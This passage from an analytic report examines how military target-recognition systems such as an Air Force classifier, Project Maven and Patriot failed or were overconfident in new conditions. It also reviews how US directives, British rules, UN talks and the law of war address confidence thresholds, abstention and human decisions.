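with a standard error of 0.8 percentage points. Live trials alone would give a standard error of 1.3 points at that error rate, so the simulator is worth about 500 additional live trials. This works only if the simulated runs have the same mix of conditions as the live trials and the paired results usually agree. If they differed in more than about 5% of the pairs, the live trials alone would give the more precise estimate.

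## Military field reports and rules for weapons that abstain

Armies seldom publish operational test results, so most public information about target recognition in the field comes from officials' remarks, press reports and a few accident inquiries.

### The Air Force classifier

The best-known case involves an experimental US Air Force program for finding surface-to-surface missiles. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Defense One, 2021) reports an account of it by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer. The program was trained to find one missile at a time in data from a sensor with a slanting view. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, with a view from almost straight above, and had it look for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although its own estimate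 was 90%.

The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed in this case, so nobody can tell which change caused the failure. People still often cite it as an example of the effect of a new viewing angle.

Simpson's 90% could be the program's average confidence or the share of its answers that passed some threshold. In the first case, the program was overconfident by 65 percentage points, about as much as the Earth-observation encoders were under sensor noise. At least half of its answers must then have had a confidence of 0.8 or more, and at least half of those were wrong. In the second case, at least 72% of the accepted answers were wrong. A threshold at that level would have been a poor safeguard in either case.

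Simpson blamed the training data, not the algorithm. That explains the low accuracy, but better training data for one new sensor wouldn't ensure that the algorithm's confidence falls when it is used with another.

### Maven in snow and jungle

Project Maven, a Pentagon programme launched in 2017, uses machine learning to find objects in drone and satellite images. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time, and 30% or less in snow. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, reports that models with a 70% success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. It says the algorithms also struggled with Ukrainian snow and with Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Manson also wrote the Bloomberg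 report, so her book does not independently confirm it.

These figures measure Maven's accuracy, and the reports don't show whether its confidence also fell. If a well-calibrated network's accuracy halved in snow, its average confidence would halve too, and a weapon using it would mostly hold fire. The reports also don't separate tanks that Maven missed from other objects that it mistook for tanks, and only the second kind of error leads a weapon to fire at the wrong thing.

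### Patriot in 2003

Systems that use fixed rules instead of neural networks can also make confident errors. During the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries, which classified objects by such rules, shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing the pilot. A British board of inquiry found that Patriot had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars because the rules for that class were too broad. The Patriot crew also received no identification signal from the Tornado and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited.

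Rules that are too broad work much like a threshold that is too low, but investigators could read Patriot's rules afterwards and identify the faulty ones. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that engineers can trace how older weapons reached a decision, whereas a neural network's decision rules emerge from training.

The error rate in this case also depends heavily on the denominator. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out in 2005 that Patriot units may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times during the war. Two wrongful attacks would be a tiny fraction of those observations. But Patriot also engaged nine ballistic missiles, so its selective risk, the share of its engagements that were against friendly aircraft, was two in 11, or 18%.

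### What the reports leave out

The public has no logs, per-image confidence scores or trial counts for the Air Force and Maven cases. The number of trials matters because 5 right answers out of 20 and 500 out of 2,000 both give 25%, but the first result is compatible with a true accuracy from about 9% to 49%.

The people who supply the figures also have interests. Simpson wanted the Air Force to continue with the technology, and critics of autonomous weapons have reason to repeat the worst numbers. Details can change when the figures are repeated. Air Force Times later wrote that the classifier scored 25% "in real conditions", although Defense One had described a test of an experimental program. Successful abstentions, such as a weapon correctly leaving a truck alone, go unreported.

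A later case shows that some errors lie outside the classifier. On February 28, 2026, a strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that over 170 people died, mostly students, and that critics blamed errors in the war on overreliance on AI. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* links the strike to failures in the military's ageing target databases. If a database wrongly lists a school as a military building, a network can recognize the building correctly, with well-calibrated confidence, and the attack will still hit a school.

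Proposals in Congress would improve the record. One would require the Pentagon to record the data and logic that autonomous weapons use to select targets, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a bill that would require reports to Congress on incidents with such weapons. To calculate selective risk from these records, investigators would also need to know what the weapon hit.

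### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) is the main US policy on weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. The Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the first version to November 2012.

Under the 2023 text, testing must provide sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as anticipated in realistic environments against adaptive adversaries who take "realistic and practicable countermeasures". Tests on artificially corrupted images can't meet that standard by themselves, because they don't include an opponent who reacts to the weapon.

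The weapon must also complete its engagements within the time, area and other environmental and operational limits its commanders intend. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing. This is the closest the directive comes to an abstention rule, but it applies when the weapon can't stay within the limits, not when its confidence is low. If clear weather is one of the limits, the weapon needs a separate way to detect fog. If the opponent jams the radio link, the weapon can't get operator input and must end the engagement.

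The directive uses the word "confidence" only for the trust that people can place in a tested weapon, and it does not mention calibration or a confidence threshold. It makes a senior official responsible for work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" but gives no numbers. It leaves the standards for operational tests, and for collecting data after fielding, to the Pentagon's test office. In December 2024, that office issued DoD Manual 5000.101 on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

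Under the directive's definition, minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". This rules out making an abstention rule safe by setting the threshold so high that the weapon never fires. A weapon therefore needs adequate coverage as well as an acceptable selective risk, and officials have to decide what levels of each to accept.

An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. The directive exempts several types of weapon from this review, including semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defensive ones, and the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review for urgent military need. The testing requirements apply even without the review.

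After initial operational testing, engineers must check that any change to the software has not degraded critical safety features. The armed service that owns the weapon must also monitor the weapon's operating environment for changes that call for more tests. The directive doesn't settle whether an abstention threshold is a critical safety feature, but if it is, engineers must check it again whenever they retrain the network. The directive also has no specific rule for networks that update themselves in use. It does require proof that engineers can quickly reprogram a weapon's algorithms on new data. This would help an army respond to a new decoy, but each new version of the network may need a new threshold.

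Practice may fall short of these rules. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The office questioned officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets. Officials from three projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, although a 2021 Pentagon memo calls for this. Some projects were at an early stage, and the sample was small, at ten of more than 300 projects. Still, without monitoring, nobody would notice if a threshold stopped working.

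### The revision of 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders faster adoption of AI. According to Mondaq, it gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update Directive 3000.09 and requires a review every year. The revision was still pending on July 24, when Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the directive's definitions. The provisions described above date from January 2023, and a new version could change them.

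Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven, told Breaking Defense that 90 days was enough for modest changes but hardly for a sweeping overhaul. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the new version shortened testing. Testing in several kinds of weather and terrain takes time, so it would be an obvious thing to cut.

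Hegseth has already shortened approvals for weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* summarizes his memo of September 28, which lets the services repeat a system's safety review for a particular use only if a material change has added new risks. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. This is sensible for a defence against drones, where holding fire can also lead to deaths. But if reviewers count only hardware and software changes as material, they may miss a move from desert to snow, which can ruin calibration even though the weapon stays the same.

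### British policy and the UN talks

The British Ministry of Defence published its rules, JSP 936, in November 2024. They build on principles from 2022, which require the ministry to review and test a system's performance regularly, particularly if the system learns over time or moves to a new context. These principles address shift more directly than many rules do. They call for "acceptable performance parameters", but the people responsible for each system set the values.

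In talks under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a group of government experts has until the treaty's review conference in November 2026 to settle on elements of a possible agreement. The group decides by consensus, so a single state can block the result. Its drafts focus on human judgement and control, and on limits to where and for how long a weapon may operate and what it may be used against.

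### Doubt and verification in the law of war

The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions contains duties that matter for abstention. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt, and Article 52 contains a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilian purposes, such as schools and houses. Article 57 requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military.

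The treaty doesn't quantify doubt. Britain declared when it ratified the treaty that the rule on persons applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) that the law requires reasonable, good-faith judgements based on what combatants know or should know, not absolute certainty. The United States is not a party to the protocol but accepts its principles of distinction and proportionality as customary law.

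An army might therefore define "no doubt" as a confidence of 0.95 or more, but Trumbull's account suggests that this would not be enough, because the duties apply to people, who can't delegate them to a machine. The figure can only be part of the information a commander relies on. If tests have shown that predictions made with 0.95 confidence are correct 70% of the time in fog, or if the army should have run such tests and didn't, relying on the figure in fog is hard to call reasonable.

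The network's classes also differ from the legal categories. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a truck or a bridge may become one only through its use. A network can correctly classify an object as a truck without any information about whether it is carrying ammunition or flour. If a second look or another sensor is feasible, Article 57 may require it even when confidence is high. Holding fire below a confidence threshold can help an army respect the rule on doubt, but a score above the threshold doesn't prove that the army has done so.

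Trumbull gives the example of an imaginary drone that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but mistakes 10% of school buses for them. The share of its attacks that hit buses depends on where it flies. That share is about 0.1% if the drone meets 100 armoured vehicles for every bus, 9% if it meets equal numbers, and 83% if it meets 50 buses for every armoured vehicle.

Trumbull would let commanders change those conditions. They could send the drone only at night, when buses are usually empty, and keep it at least 500 feet from schools. These limits reduce the danger to children without improving the network. But darkness changes the images, so error rates measured by day may no longer hold. Trumbull expects networks trained on synthetic data to perform "slightly differently" in new surroundings. The radar experiments suggest the difference can be large. One network trained without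 real images identified only 43% of its targets.

### Thresholds, certification and human decisions

A confidence threshold is most useful when no person can decide in time or communicate with the weapon. DAIS, the US-British research programme, proposed warning decision makers when a network is uncertain. The same warning could make a weapon hold fire when its radio link is down. Americans for Responsible Innovation accept that a lost link is the strongest argument for autonomy, but point out that nobody can then recall the weapon. If the network is as confidently wrong as the Air Force classifier was, the threshold won't stop the attack either.

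Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former Navy fighter pilot, argues for certification in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). She doubts that "meaningful human control", which many opponents of autonomous weapons demand, would prevent mistakes. In 1994, US F-15 pilots mistook two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq for Iraqi ones and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. An investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident.

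Cummings wants people to certify whether a target is legitimate and under what conditions, and to certify separately that the weapon can identify it. For moving or unexpected targets, the weapon would have to perform significantly better than people in similar circumstances. She considers the Tomahawk cruise missile good enough for fixed, well-mapped targets, but in 2019 she thought no weapon relying on machine-learned vision met the standard for moving ones. Maven would also have failed to meet it, with a reported 60% compared with 84% for soldiers.

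Certifying a weapon for stated conditions fits the evidence that a network's calibration depends on conditions. But it still requires a reliable way to tell when the weapon is outside those conditions, and an opponent has good reason to force it outside them. Cummings acknowledges that engineers don't know how to predict when a vision algorithm will misidentify something, so a certificate can only describe how the weapon performed in the cases testers tried. Americans for Responsible Innovation would require certification before the Pentagon awards a contract, with a document that lists representative training data, known failures and suitable uses.

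The same group also asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal attack, with waivers for commanders and an exception for urgent defence. The Ukrainian drone companies that spoke to Military Times all said that an operator already makes the final decision to strike, though they have an obvious interest in saying so.

US doctrine may be moving the other way. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, targeting principles approved in April 2026 envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official responded that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions.

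Americans for Responsible Innovation considers monitoring the weakest form of human involvement because people under time pressure tend to approve what the machine recommends. The proposed five-second minimum for decisions may not change that, since the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. If an operator's screen shows a confidence of 0.95 for answers that are right only 70% of the time, five seconds of thought won't reveal the error. The operator needs information that the network didn't have, such as a view from another sensor or a report from someone on the ground.
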